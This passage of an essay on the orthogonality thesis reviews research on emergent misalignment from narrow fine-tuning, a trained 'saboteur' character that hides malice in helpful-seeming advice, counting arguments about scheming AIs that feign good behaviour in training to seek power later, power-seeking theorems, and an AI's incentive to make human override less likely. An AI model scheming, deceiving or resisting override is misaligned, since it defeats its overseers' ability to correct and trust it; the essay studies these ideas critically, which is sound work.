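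Looking inside the network helps only partly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The agent performed well when the researchers transformed a task without making it harder, but goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task affected its behaviour. A probe can show that a network keeps track of where the cheese is, but this doesn't establish that the cheese is its goal, because a mouse that is afraid of cheese would keep track of it too.

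### What counts as having a capability

Intelligence raises a similar problem. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis of ability to AI. On their account, a model has a capability if there are some background conditions, such as a way of wording the question, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They don't assume that models are agents, so they say a model "tries" to add if being directed at adding is the best explanation of its output.

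Requiring reliability excludes a program that picks every word at random, even though it could in principle produce any correct answer. Requiring that the model be trying to do the task excludes coincidences. Suppose someone tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it isn't adding. Harding and Sharadin test for this by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign.

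They admit that behaviour may not settle which explanation is best. Their account also makes tests of capability depend partly on what a model is aiming at, which matters for the thesis. Suppose a network knows the right answers but gives wrong ones because it wants to mislead people. On their account, the wrong answers don't count against its capability, because it wasn't trying to answer correctly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a simpler definition, on which a task is within a model's capability if the model's chance of success exceeds a set margin. By that standard the network lacks the capability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a third approach, which looks for a part of the network that can do the calculation, whether or not that part is active. By that standard the network may well have the capability.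 So two researchers could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether wanting to mislead people had made a network less intelligent.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In the best-known experiments on how training changes a model's values, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. This means they trained the finished model a little further, in this case on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing computer code with security flaws. Unexpectedly, the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed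 in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

At least one ordinary training run produces a model that behaves badly in general, which is evidence for reachability. The same result is evidence that developers did not know how to train a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the broadly bad behavior.

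*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) later measured how typical the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of code, with two seeds each. They trained one copy on insecure code and another on secure code, and had both complete 240 neutral sentences three times. After "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. Another AI model scored each completion from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the insecure copy did, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

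| Model | Weights (billions) | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 | none | none |

Only 7 of the 24 combinations of model and seed show a significant effect, so broad misalignment was reachable but not typical. Three models show it with one seed and not with the other. That doesn't prove that the seed made the difference, because a real effect can fail to reach significance. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 missed the threshold with a difference of 1.34, which is larger than either of the significant differences for Qwen3-235B.

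With insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect with both seeds only in models of more than 200 billion weights, but an effect that is rare across runs on one kind of data can be common across runs on another. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, cars and several other subjects misaligned it more than insecure code did, and that subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, a model with only 7 billion weights, gave aligned answers more than 95 per cent of the time before it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Afterwards, its chance of giving a misaligned answer was over 40 per cent.

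### Can a model learn only the narrow lesson?

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of the skill by step 8 of 40, when it still behaved no worse in general than the copy trained on secure code. Across the seven affected runs, the last safe copy averaged 93 per cent of the skill. So training for fewer steps, with everything else the same, can produce a different character.

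Changing the training objective can also keep misalignment narrow. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a summary of the work that included the expert survey, describes adding a penalty for behaving differently from the original model outside medicine. The resulting models gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved normally. Training can therefore produce narrow misalignment, and developers now know how to do it, but ordinary training tends to produce the broad kind, which the same researchers found to be more stable and efficient.

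A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that summary suggested why general villainy might score better than bad advice confined to medicine. A narrowly bad model has to detect that a question is medical, and pays a heavy penalty whenever it fails to. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the penalty for each answer is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the answer in the training data. A model that is always bad gives it a probability of 0.5 and has an average penalty of 0.69. A narrowly bad model does the same on 19 questions in 20, but takes the last for a non-medical question and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001. Its average penalty is

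$$0.95\times 0.69+0.05\times 6.91\approx 1.00 .$$

Training would favour the model that is always bad, even though nobody asked for it to be bad in general. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to reach a different solution. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better in general. This is compatible with the success of the added penalty, because the penalty changed the objective and not just the schedule.

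Much of the bad character seems to exist before fine-tuning begins. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the original model's internal activity that fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of bad data draws on. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks the parts of each fine-tuned model by their role in misalignment, and three of the top five are the same in every model. If the character is already in the network, a short fine-tuning run can bring it out. These experiments don't show that an equally short run could produce a character that was absent from the network's training text.

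There are reasons to be cautious about the findings on emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses it, but most of that rapid recovery vanished when they controlled for response length. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an objection by Minder and colleagues that training on only narrow data poorly represents how developers train models, and that experimenters should mix in ordinary data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight models and thirteen datasets, warns that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may misbehave in entirely different ways.

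It is also doubtful that any of these models acquired a new final goal. One of them recommended crimes in a fifth of its answers, but a model whose final goal was to promote crime would presumably do so more consistently or hide the goal. The experiments show that training can change broad tendencies in conduct, which is relevant to what goals it could produce, but none is known to have produced a system that pursues one thing for its own sake.

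### Training a character on purpose

Developers also try to give models particular values. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of a method that AI companies use privately. They chose 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one, one that puts human flourishing first, and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. For each, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. They had a larger model answer in character and trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on those too. They did this with three models with 4 to 8 billion weights.

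To see what had changed, they had each model choose between pairs of traits from a list of about 150 and act on its choice without naming it. Another model then judged which trait it had picked. Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the average was 0.87, so models that had started out with different preferences ended up with much the same ones.

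The new characters were also fairly hard to remove. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual way, and the retrained model then continued after the prompt "Tell me more." A classifier that identified the character from the continuation scored 0.95 for two of the models and 0.86 for the third, where 1 is perfect.

Here the developers named each character in advance and got something recognisably like it, for 11 characters in three models. This is evidence that they had a known method and could control its results, rather than succeeding by luck. The evidence covers only characters that people can describe and that a larger model can already act out. A cheerful or sarcastic manner isn't a final goal. The character that puts humanity first comes closer to having one, but these tests of style and preference can't show what it would sacrifice for humanity.

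### Does an unusual goal make a model less capable?

If strange or malicious values made a network stupid, the orthogonality thesis would be doubtful on the training reading, whatever is true of ideal agents. Maiya and colleagues gave three of their characters five standard tests before and after training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points.

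| Character | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.4 | 74.1 | 60.6 |
| Flourishing | 64.1 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| Loving | 65.3 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Saboteur | 53.9 | 73.5 | 56.8 |

The saboteur version of Llama lost 13.5 points, but the saboteur version of Qwen lost less than one. If malice itself damaged a network's thinking, Qwen's score would probably have dropped more. On a test of resistance to common misconceptions, all three saboteur versions did much worse than the originals.

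These scores can't settle the question, because the saboteur's constitution calls for plausible but misleading information, and its training data contained many subtly wrong answers. As Maiya and colleagues point out, the lower scores may be the intended result of the training. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a fair test would count only the questions the saboteur was trying to answer correctly. The benevolent characters sometimes scored lower too. Qwen's score on the misconceptions test fell by about 7 points with both of them, while its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by more than 10.

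A cleaner experiment would train a model to have a pointless goal that still leaves it good reason to answer correctly, such as a love of paperclips, and compare it with a model that had the same amount of training in an ordinary character. The experiment would also need larger models and harder tasks, because such a goal might not affect a chatbot's performance but might greatly worsen that of an agent that has to plan for months.

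### Narrow objectives

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that we stop asking what goals an imaginary superintelligence might have and ask instead whether we can realistically create a general intelligence with a specific goal. The essay's answer so far is no, because decades of training systems on narrow objectives have produced narrow systems. Protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines model only the board. Language prediction has generalised further than most objectives, but the essay calls its results uneven. Its claim that language models are poor at understanding images is out of date.

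The evidence from narrow systems doesn't separate the effects of a narrow goal from those of narrow training data. A chess engine trained only on chess positions would learn nothing about the weather, however broad its objective. Predicting the next word is also a narrow objective, but it has produced broad abilities because the training text covers nearly everything people write about. The failures of narrow systems are evidence that a single training run on narrow data won't produce general intelligence, but they are little evidence about training a network on broad data first and giving it a peculiar goal afterwards, as Maiya and colleagues did with their characters.

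Training on a narrow objective can still fail if the agent gets too little feedback. Suppose an agent is rewarded only when it finishes a task that takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. If it starts by choosing at random, it will need about $4^{20}$ attempts, or a trillion, to succeed once, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore often add rewards for intermediate steps, such as exploring or collecting materials, and the agent may come to value those steps for themselves. With a limited budget, it is easier to train goals that provide early and frequent feedback than goals that are rewarded only at the end.

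### Values as filters

Heylighen's objection, that evolved intelligence comes with values built in, rests on an argument about computation. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives some $30^{60}\approx 4\times10^{88}$ possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. Ordinary life offers far more options than chess. An agent that tried to work out every consequence before judging any would never act, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Animals avoid it because their values direct their attention. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry without any reasoning about poison. Heylighen holds that language models avoid it in a similar way, by directly producing continuations that people would find plausible, which are mostly both true and decent. A machine that judged everything by the number of paperclips would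 lose these filters and have too many possibilities to evaluate.

The argument works against a machine that searches blindly. But chess programs beat every human player without examining $10^{88}$ sequences, because training has taught them which moves are worth considering, and they learned this from a goal as narrow as checkmate. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn what matters for making paperclips. Most of what it learned would be useful for any large project, such as where to find energy and which machines are about to break. Heylighen would probably answer that such learned filters are themselves values, but they would be values that serve as means, and the final goal could still be paperclips.

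The evidence on emergent misalignment also poses a problem for his account of language models. He writes that "Killing innocent people is OK" is practically certain not to occur as a continuation, since authors mostly write what their readers find acceptable. But authors also write villains, and training on a few thousand examples of bad code or bad advice was enough to make a model act like one. Models learn many kinds of human character from text, and they mostly imitate the decent ones until further training changes that.

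His argument is persuasive as a claim about cost. Human writing is the cheapest known source of broad knowledge about what matters in a situation, but it also reflects human concerns. Developers who start from it might have to spend much more to produce a mind with none of those concerns, which would limit what training can produce within a budget.

### Selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes logical orthogonality but argues against what it calls empirical orthogonality, the claim that pointless goals remain a plausible endpoint of many rounds of training, self-modification and competition. It argues that agents which value intelligence, open options and a better understanding of the world for their own sake have a "systematic Darwinian advantage" over agents that must keep translating a goal such as making paperclips into the terms of each new theory.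 It concludes that the process should end in minds that pursue more intelligence, though those minds need not be kind to anyone.

Its main evidence is human history. Evolution gave people a desire for status and for exploring new places, and as their knowledge grew, these desires led them to do mathematics, build rockets and map the early universe. This is a good example of goals broadening, but a weaker example of goals converging on intelligence, since most people who are free to do as they like don't spend their time trying to become more intelligent.

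The traits that selection favours also depend on who or what does the selecting. Wolves and pugs descend from the same ancestors, but people chose which pugs would breed, and did not choose them for cunning. At present, companies decide which AI models to copy and which to delete. Heylighen, who also reasons from selection, concludes that technology evolves to be more useful to its users. The two arguments reach opposite conclusions because one is about AIs competing with each other in the wild and the other is about customers choosing among products.

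Selection also takes time. Suppose that agents that value intelligence for its own sake multiply 1 per cent faster in each round than agents that want paperclips, and that both start out equally common. The agents that value intelligence make up 52.5 per cent of the population after 10 rounds and more than 99.99 per cent after 1,000. A paperclip maximiser that defeated all its rivals in the first few rounds would end the competition before this small advantage mattered. The essay calls this the strongest objection and replies that a sole ruler still faces hard problems, such as repairing itself and policing its descendants. A paperclip maximiser would face these problems, but it could pursue intelligence as a means of solving them and still want paperclips.

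One reader of the essay questioned whether selection favours intelligence, since ants are enormously successful and swarms of simple programs that copied themselves quickly and with few resources might outcompete a few brilliant ones. Someone replied in the same thread that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. Other readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, not which would grow and survive in competition. They are right about Arbital's version of the thesis, but their objection doesn't affect the essay's claim about competition.

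To its credit, the essay lists five findings that would count against it:

- increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets when their picture of the world changes;
- systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open;
- agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments;
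- reflection does not tend to unsettle parochial goals, in people or in AIs;
- a single dominant system locks in a simple goal before selection can act.

Some of these would be hard to recognise. A model that abandons its training target may never have had it as a goal, just as the one-weight network whose goal was praise never had the goal of curing disease. Almost any agent has reason to keep its options open, whatever its final goal, so an observer could not tell from this behaviour whether a system's goal had drifted. The contest between agents with different targets is the most practical of the five, because researchers could run it in a simulated world and give each side the same amount of computation, though the outcome might depend on which world they chose.

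The evidence from humans is mixed on whether learning a new theory changes a person's existing goals. One reader remarked that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course in quantum mechanics. Another replied that people who stop believing in God sometimes change their whole lives. The difference may be that a believer's goals refer to God, while hardly anyone's goals refer to anything that quantum mechanics revised.

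## From what is possible to what is likely

Many people who cite the orthogonality thesis treat it as a statistical claim, that learning how intelligent an agent is tells you nothing about its goals. Let $P(g)$ be the probability that an agent has the goal $g$, and let $P(g\mid i)$ be that probability once you know that its level of intelligence is $i$. On the statistical reading, for every goal and every level of intelligence,

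$$P(g\mid i)=P(g).$$

Statisticians call this independence. Bostrom's thesis doesn't imply it, as the invented population of AIs in the table shows. Each figure is the probability that an AI picked at random from this population has that combination of intelligence and goal.

| | Curing disease | Winning praise | Making paperclips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest intelligence | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
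| High intelligence | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

None of the six combinations has a probability of zero, so all of them are possible. But intelligence is strong evidence about goals. An AI picked at random has a 31 per cent chance of wanting paperclips. If you learn that it is highly intelligent, that chance falls to 2 per cent, and the chance that it wants to cure disease rises from 49 to 88 per cent.

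The correlation between intelligence and goals doesn't show that intelligence improves an AI's goals. One company might build more intelligent AIs for medicine while another builds less intelligent ones for factories. Intelligence would then predict goals across the whole population of AIs, even though neither affected the other.

Even if intelligence and goals were independent, most AIs could still have good goals. Suppose both rows of the table were 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01. Knowing an AI's intelligence would then not help you predict its goal, but 90 per cent of AIs at either level would want to cure disease. A pessimist who relies on independence also has to show that good goals are rare among AIs in general.

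### Evidence that people read it this way

The two small polls in the Effective Altruism Forum essay suggest that readers disagree about what the thesis means, but they can't show how common each reading is. The essay offers a guess that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to mean independence, and the polls don't support a much narrower range.

The essay also cites passages by three other people or groups, which are better evidence in one respect, because no pollster chose the wording. David Denkenberger and colleagues, in a paper on emergency food supplies, describe an advanced AI's goals as "essentially arbitrary" and cite Bostrom. The philosopher William MacAskill writes of the AI in the scenario most closely associated with Bostrom's book, "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims." Robert Miles, who makes videos about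 AI safety, asked in a comment why we should expect to hit the target without a specific reason to think we will be sampling from a tiny part of an enormous space.

Only the first passage comes close to stating independence, and even there "arbitrary" might just mean that any goal is possible. MacAskill's sentence is about probability, but someone could believe it just because human values are hard to specify. Miles's question is a separate, popular argument.

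The original papers make the confusion easy. Armstrong writes that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". The word "could" makes this a claim about possibility, but a reader who skims over it will think the sentence describes what intelligent agents are like.

### The counting argument

Miles's question suggests an argument from the number of possible goals to a prediction:

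> 1. A superintelligence could have any of an enormous number of final goals.
> 2. Nearly all of those goals would be disastrous for people if a superintelligence pursued them.
> 3. Nothing we know makes any of these goals more likely than the others.
>
> So a superintelligence would almost certainly have a disastrous goal.

The first premise is the orthogonality thesis. The second needs support, because most goals have nothing to do with people, and counting grains of sand sounds harmless. Bostrom supports it with instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal. A machine that wanted to count sand forever might take the resources that people need to live. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends this step, arguing that huge amounts of power would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate amounts. The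 step is weaker for goals that an agent can finish. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would delay the delivery. So the second premise depends partly on how many possible goals are open-ended.

The third premise turns a claim about what is possible into a claim about what is likely. It relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works well for a shuffled pack of cards, but when we apply it to goals, the probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

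Suppose a superintelligence will want either to look after people or to make as many as possible of one of 1,000 kinds of object, such as paperclips or staples. Only the first goal is good for us. The table shows how likely that goal is under five ways of assigning probabilities.

| How the probabilities are assigned | Chance of the good goal |
|---|---|
| Each of the 1,001 goals is equally likely | 0.1% |
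| "People" and "objects" are equally likely | 50% |
| There are 9,000 versions of looking after people, and each version is as likely as each object | 90% |
| Simpler goals are likelier: each object takes 12 bits to describe, and looking after people takes 15 | 0.01% |
| The same, but looking after people takes only 3 bits | 34% |

The versions in the third row are all good for us but differ in how they balance things like health and freedom. Counting them separately is arbitrary, since we could also divide paperclips by size and colour, but the first row is just as arbitrary because it counts paperclips of every size as one goal. In the last two rows, each extra bit halves a goal's weight. Fifteen bits might be right for a machine that has to spell out what people need, and three for one that already understands this and only has to refer to it.

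*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random. The question is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- If you pick the two ends of the chord at random, the answer is 1/3.
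- If you pick a point at random along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2.
- If you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats all its options as equally likely, but the options differ from method to method. The question has no answer until somebody specifies how to draw the chord. Similarly, "a random goal" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how the goal is picked.

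A commenter replied that good goals would get a tiny share of the probability under almost any method, unless someone deliberately built information about human values into it. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and compared it to a case in biology. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produced legs anyway because they are useful.

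The commenter is right that we need a reason to expect human values in particular, but developers may be supplying one by training AIs on human writing and rewarding them for being helpful. The commenter largely accepted this and gave some made-up numbers to illustrate it. The chance that a superintelligence is friendly might be one in $10^{9999}$ if it is a random neural network, about 20 per cent if developers built it from a network trained on human text, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. On these numbers, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on training, and the original count hardly matters.

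The example with 1,001 goals shows how this works. If all the goals start out equally likely, the odds of the good one are 1 to 1,000. Evidence about training then multiplies those odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}=\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times k,$$

where $k$ is how strongly training favours the good goal over each of the others. If $k$ is 100, the chance of the good goal is still only 9 per cent. If $k$ is 10,000, it is 91 per cent. The count matters if we know nothing about $k$, but a better estimate of $k$ would tell us much more than a better count.

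### Schemers and restaurants

The most discussed counting argument is about AIs that only pretend to be good. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asked whether ordinary training might produce a schemer, roughly an AI that performs well in training to gain power later for itself or other AIs.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It could want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it cared about the distant future, because it would collect coins now in order to pursue its real goal later. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

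Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he puts more weight on what he calls the hazy one. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so unless we have some reason to think training avoids them all, we should take the possibility of scheming seriously. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

He explains his doubts about the strict version with an analogy. Bob went out for a meal in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he was equally likely to choose any restaurant, the chance that he ate Chinese food is about 91 per cent. But people often choose a cuisine first, and Bob may love Mexican food. If you don't know his tastes, you might reasonably put the chance closer to 50 per cent. Training may likewise favour one class of models over another, regardless of how many models are in each class.

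Carlsmith also considers whether training favours schemers because their goals can be simpler, but doubts that this matters much. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, whereas a model that really wants to be honest needs the complicated concept of honesty. But if a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1 per cent of its capacity for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 of them, each takes up on average no more than a millionth of its capacity. A schemer needs the concept too, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to fool them. The honest model therefore needs extra capacity only to use the concept as its goal.

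Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked both versions of the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They pointed out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible answers to each addition. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on just 992 of these additions. The number of ways to answer all 100 million questions while getting those 992 right is

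$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}\approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561},$$

and nearly all of them give wrong answers to almost every other question. If training picked one of these at random, the network would memorise its 992 answers and fail at everything else. Real networks do much better than that on additions they haven't seen.

Belrose and Pope describe work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that memorised their training examples and learned nothing general, by rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. In the same line of work, ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right, even though bad networks with similar weights existed. So ordinary training can reliably avoid bad networks even when there are many of them, including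 some close to the network it finds.

This refutes any argument that goes straight from "there are more of them" to "training will probably produce one". It is less clear how much this bears on schemers. Testing exposes a network that fails at new additions, but a schemer would pass the same test because it wants to look good. The success of neural networks on new examples therefore shows that they rarely end up incompetent, but a competent network might still have any of several motives.

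Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Justifying a number that low takes evidence against scheming, not just a refutation of an argument for it. They briefly offer some, arguing that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving.

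Carlsmith replied that if there is evidence that training disfavours schemers, it would be better to argue from that evidence directly, since it could outweigh any counting argument. He also defended a modest use of indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and you know nothing else, it seems right to give each resident a small chance of being guilty, even though nobody set up the town to make each resident equally likely to be a murderer. He thought it would have been reasonable to worry that networks would only memorise, until experiments showed that they don't.

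The discussion continued for years in the comments on the essay. One commenter asked what counting goals adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every guess about its bias is wrong, but you can still be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6. The same commenter mentioned an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to find the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to fix this, although a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels.

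Another commenter replied that this agent was far too simple to scheme. For an AI that understands its situation, almost any goal is compatible with a perfect score in training. I think this is the strongest point on Carlsmith's side, but it assumes an AI that already makes long-term plans and knows it is in training, so its strength depends on how likely training is to produce such an AI.

A separate exchange under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* was about whether weighting by simplicity avoids the principle of indifference. In the standard derivation, each bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a particular 10-bit program has a chance of $2^{-10}$, and shorter programs are more likely. Simplicity weighting therefore does rest on indifference, but about bits rather than goals. Someone replied that nobody has shown why reasoning about idealised computers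 should apply to neural networks. Both points seem correct, and together they mean that the weights need to be checked against what training does.

### What a claim about "most goals" needs

Claims that most goals would lead an AI to seek power have the same problem, because "most" also requires a way of weighing goals. Two philosophers have tried to work out what follows if we know nothing about an agent's goals.

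Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. He moves from the orthogonality thesis to the assumption that, if nobody designs Sia's desires, we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. This assumption adds a particular set of probabilities to the independence reading. He concedes it is fair to object that training Sia for a task makes her more likely to want to do it, but he sets this objection aside to see what follows from the assumption.

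He makes "random" precise with three conditions. First, how much we expect Sia to like an outcome is the same for every possible outcome. Second, she is as likely to like an outcome more than we expect as she is to like it less by the same amount, whatever that amount is. Third, learning how much she likes one outcome gives us no information about how much she likes another.

Under these conditions, for any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow assumes that she can care about which option she takes as well as about its results. He proves that if she has three options in a one-off decision, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50 per cent chance. With four options, the minimum is 12.5 per cent.

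Gallow does find some tendencies. Suppose ten prizes come up one at a time, and Sia can take the current one or wait. She takes the first only if she likes it more than the other nine. If how much she likes each prize is drawn at random from the same distribution, the first has a 1 in 10 chance of being her favourite, so she waits 90 per cent of the time. In this sense, she tends to keep her options open. She also tends to preserve her desires and somewhat favours actions with more certain results.

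None of these is quite a drive to survive or gain power. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can end a game by choosing safety, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. A random Sia tends to play, because playing leads to more choices. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number from one to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

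Gallow's third condition is hard to accept for real goals. If an agent likes a world with a million paperclips, it will probably also like one with a million and one. His random desires mostly lack this kind of order, and a sample of more orderly goals might give different results.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses weaker assumptions. The probabilities must not favor any outcome, exclude any set of desires in advance, or give any weight to agents that don't care what happens. These assumptions imply that a random agent is more likely than not to choose a position from which it can do everything it could do from the alternative, and more. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and in those cases the assumptions may not be enough to show what most agents would do.

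The paper proves this with an example, which is easy to follow when there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at one in six. The table shows how much each option is worth to two kinds of agent.

| Kind of agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
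|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Easy-to-please agents choose the first option and hard-to-please agents choose the second. What "most" agents would do therefore depends on which kind is more common, and we can't learn that by treating all outcomes alike.

The exception is an agent with a good chance of getting almost complete control. If it could bring about nearly any outcome, nearly every goal would give it a reason to take that chance, unless it had to give up a lot to try or could already expect to do very well without it. According to the paper, even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. But the paper does not claim that the goals of real AIs will be random or nearly random.

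An agent also may not try to get everything that would be useful to it. Thorstad distinguishes what is useful to an agent from what it will pursue in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow illustrates the difference with his own case. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to pursue it, because it would take too much of his time and he might fail. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that these arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. For example, a lottery ticket slightly raises your chance of becoming rich, but it is debatable whether buying one promotes that goal in a sense that gives you much reason to do it.

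To predict harm from an AI, then, we need to know how likely each goal is given how people built the AI, and how likely harm is given that goal and the AI's circumstances:

$$P(\text{harm})=\sum_g P(g\mid\text{how people built it})\times P(\text{harm}\mid g,\ \text{circumstances}).$$

The orthogonality thesis supplies neither set of probabilities. At most, it tells us that few of the goals in the sum are impossible.

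In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid assigning probabilities to goals. If people can override an AI that regards its goal as settled, the chance that they will do so lowers how much of the goal it can expect to achieve. That gives the AI some reason to make an override less likely, whatever its goal, unless the goal itself depends on the welfare of the people who can override it. Clark concedes that this argument establishes an incentive but doesn't predict what the AI will do, because it doesn't establish how strong the incentive is. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that people will override the AI, and that it would then achieve nothing. Removing that risk is worth at most 1 per cent of its goal. If removing it would mean giving up 5 per cent of the goal, the AI does better to leave people in control.

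## Which conclusions about AI each reading supports

Some people conclude from the orthogonality thesis only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, while others conclude that nobody will ever make a superintelligence safe. Five conclusions are common, and each needs a different argument. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A weaker premise is easier to defend, so it helps to find the weakest reading of "can" that makes each argument valid.

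### Five arguments

The most modest conclusion is that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

There could be a highly intelligent agent with a bad goal. If intelligence guaranteed good goals, there could be no such agent. So intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

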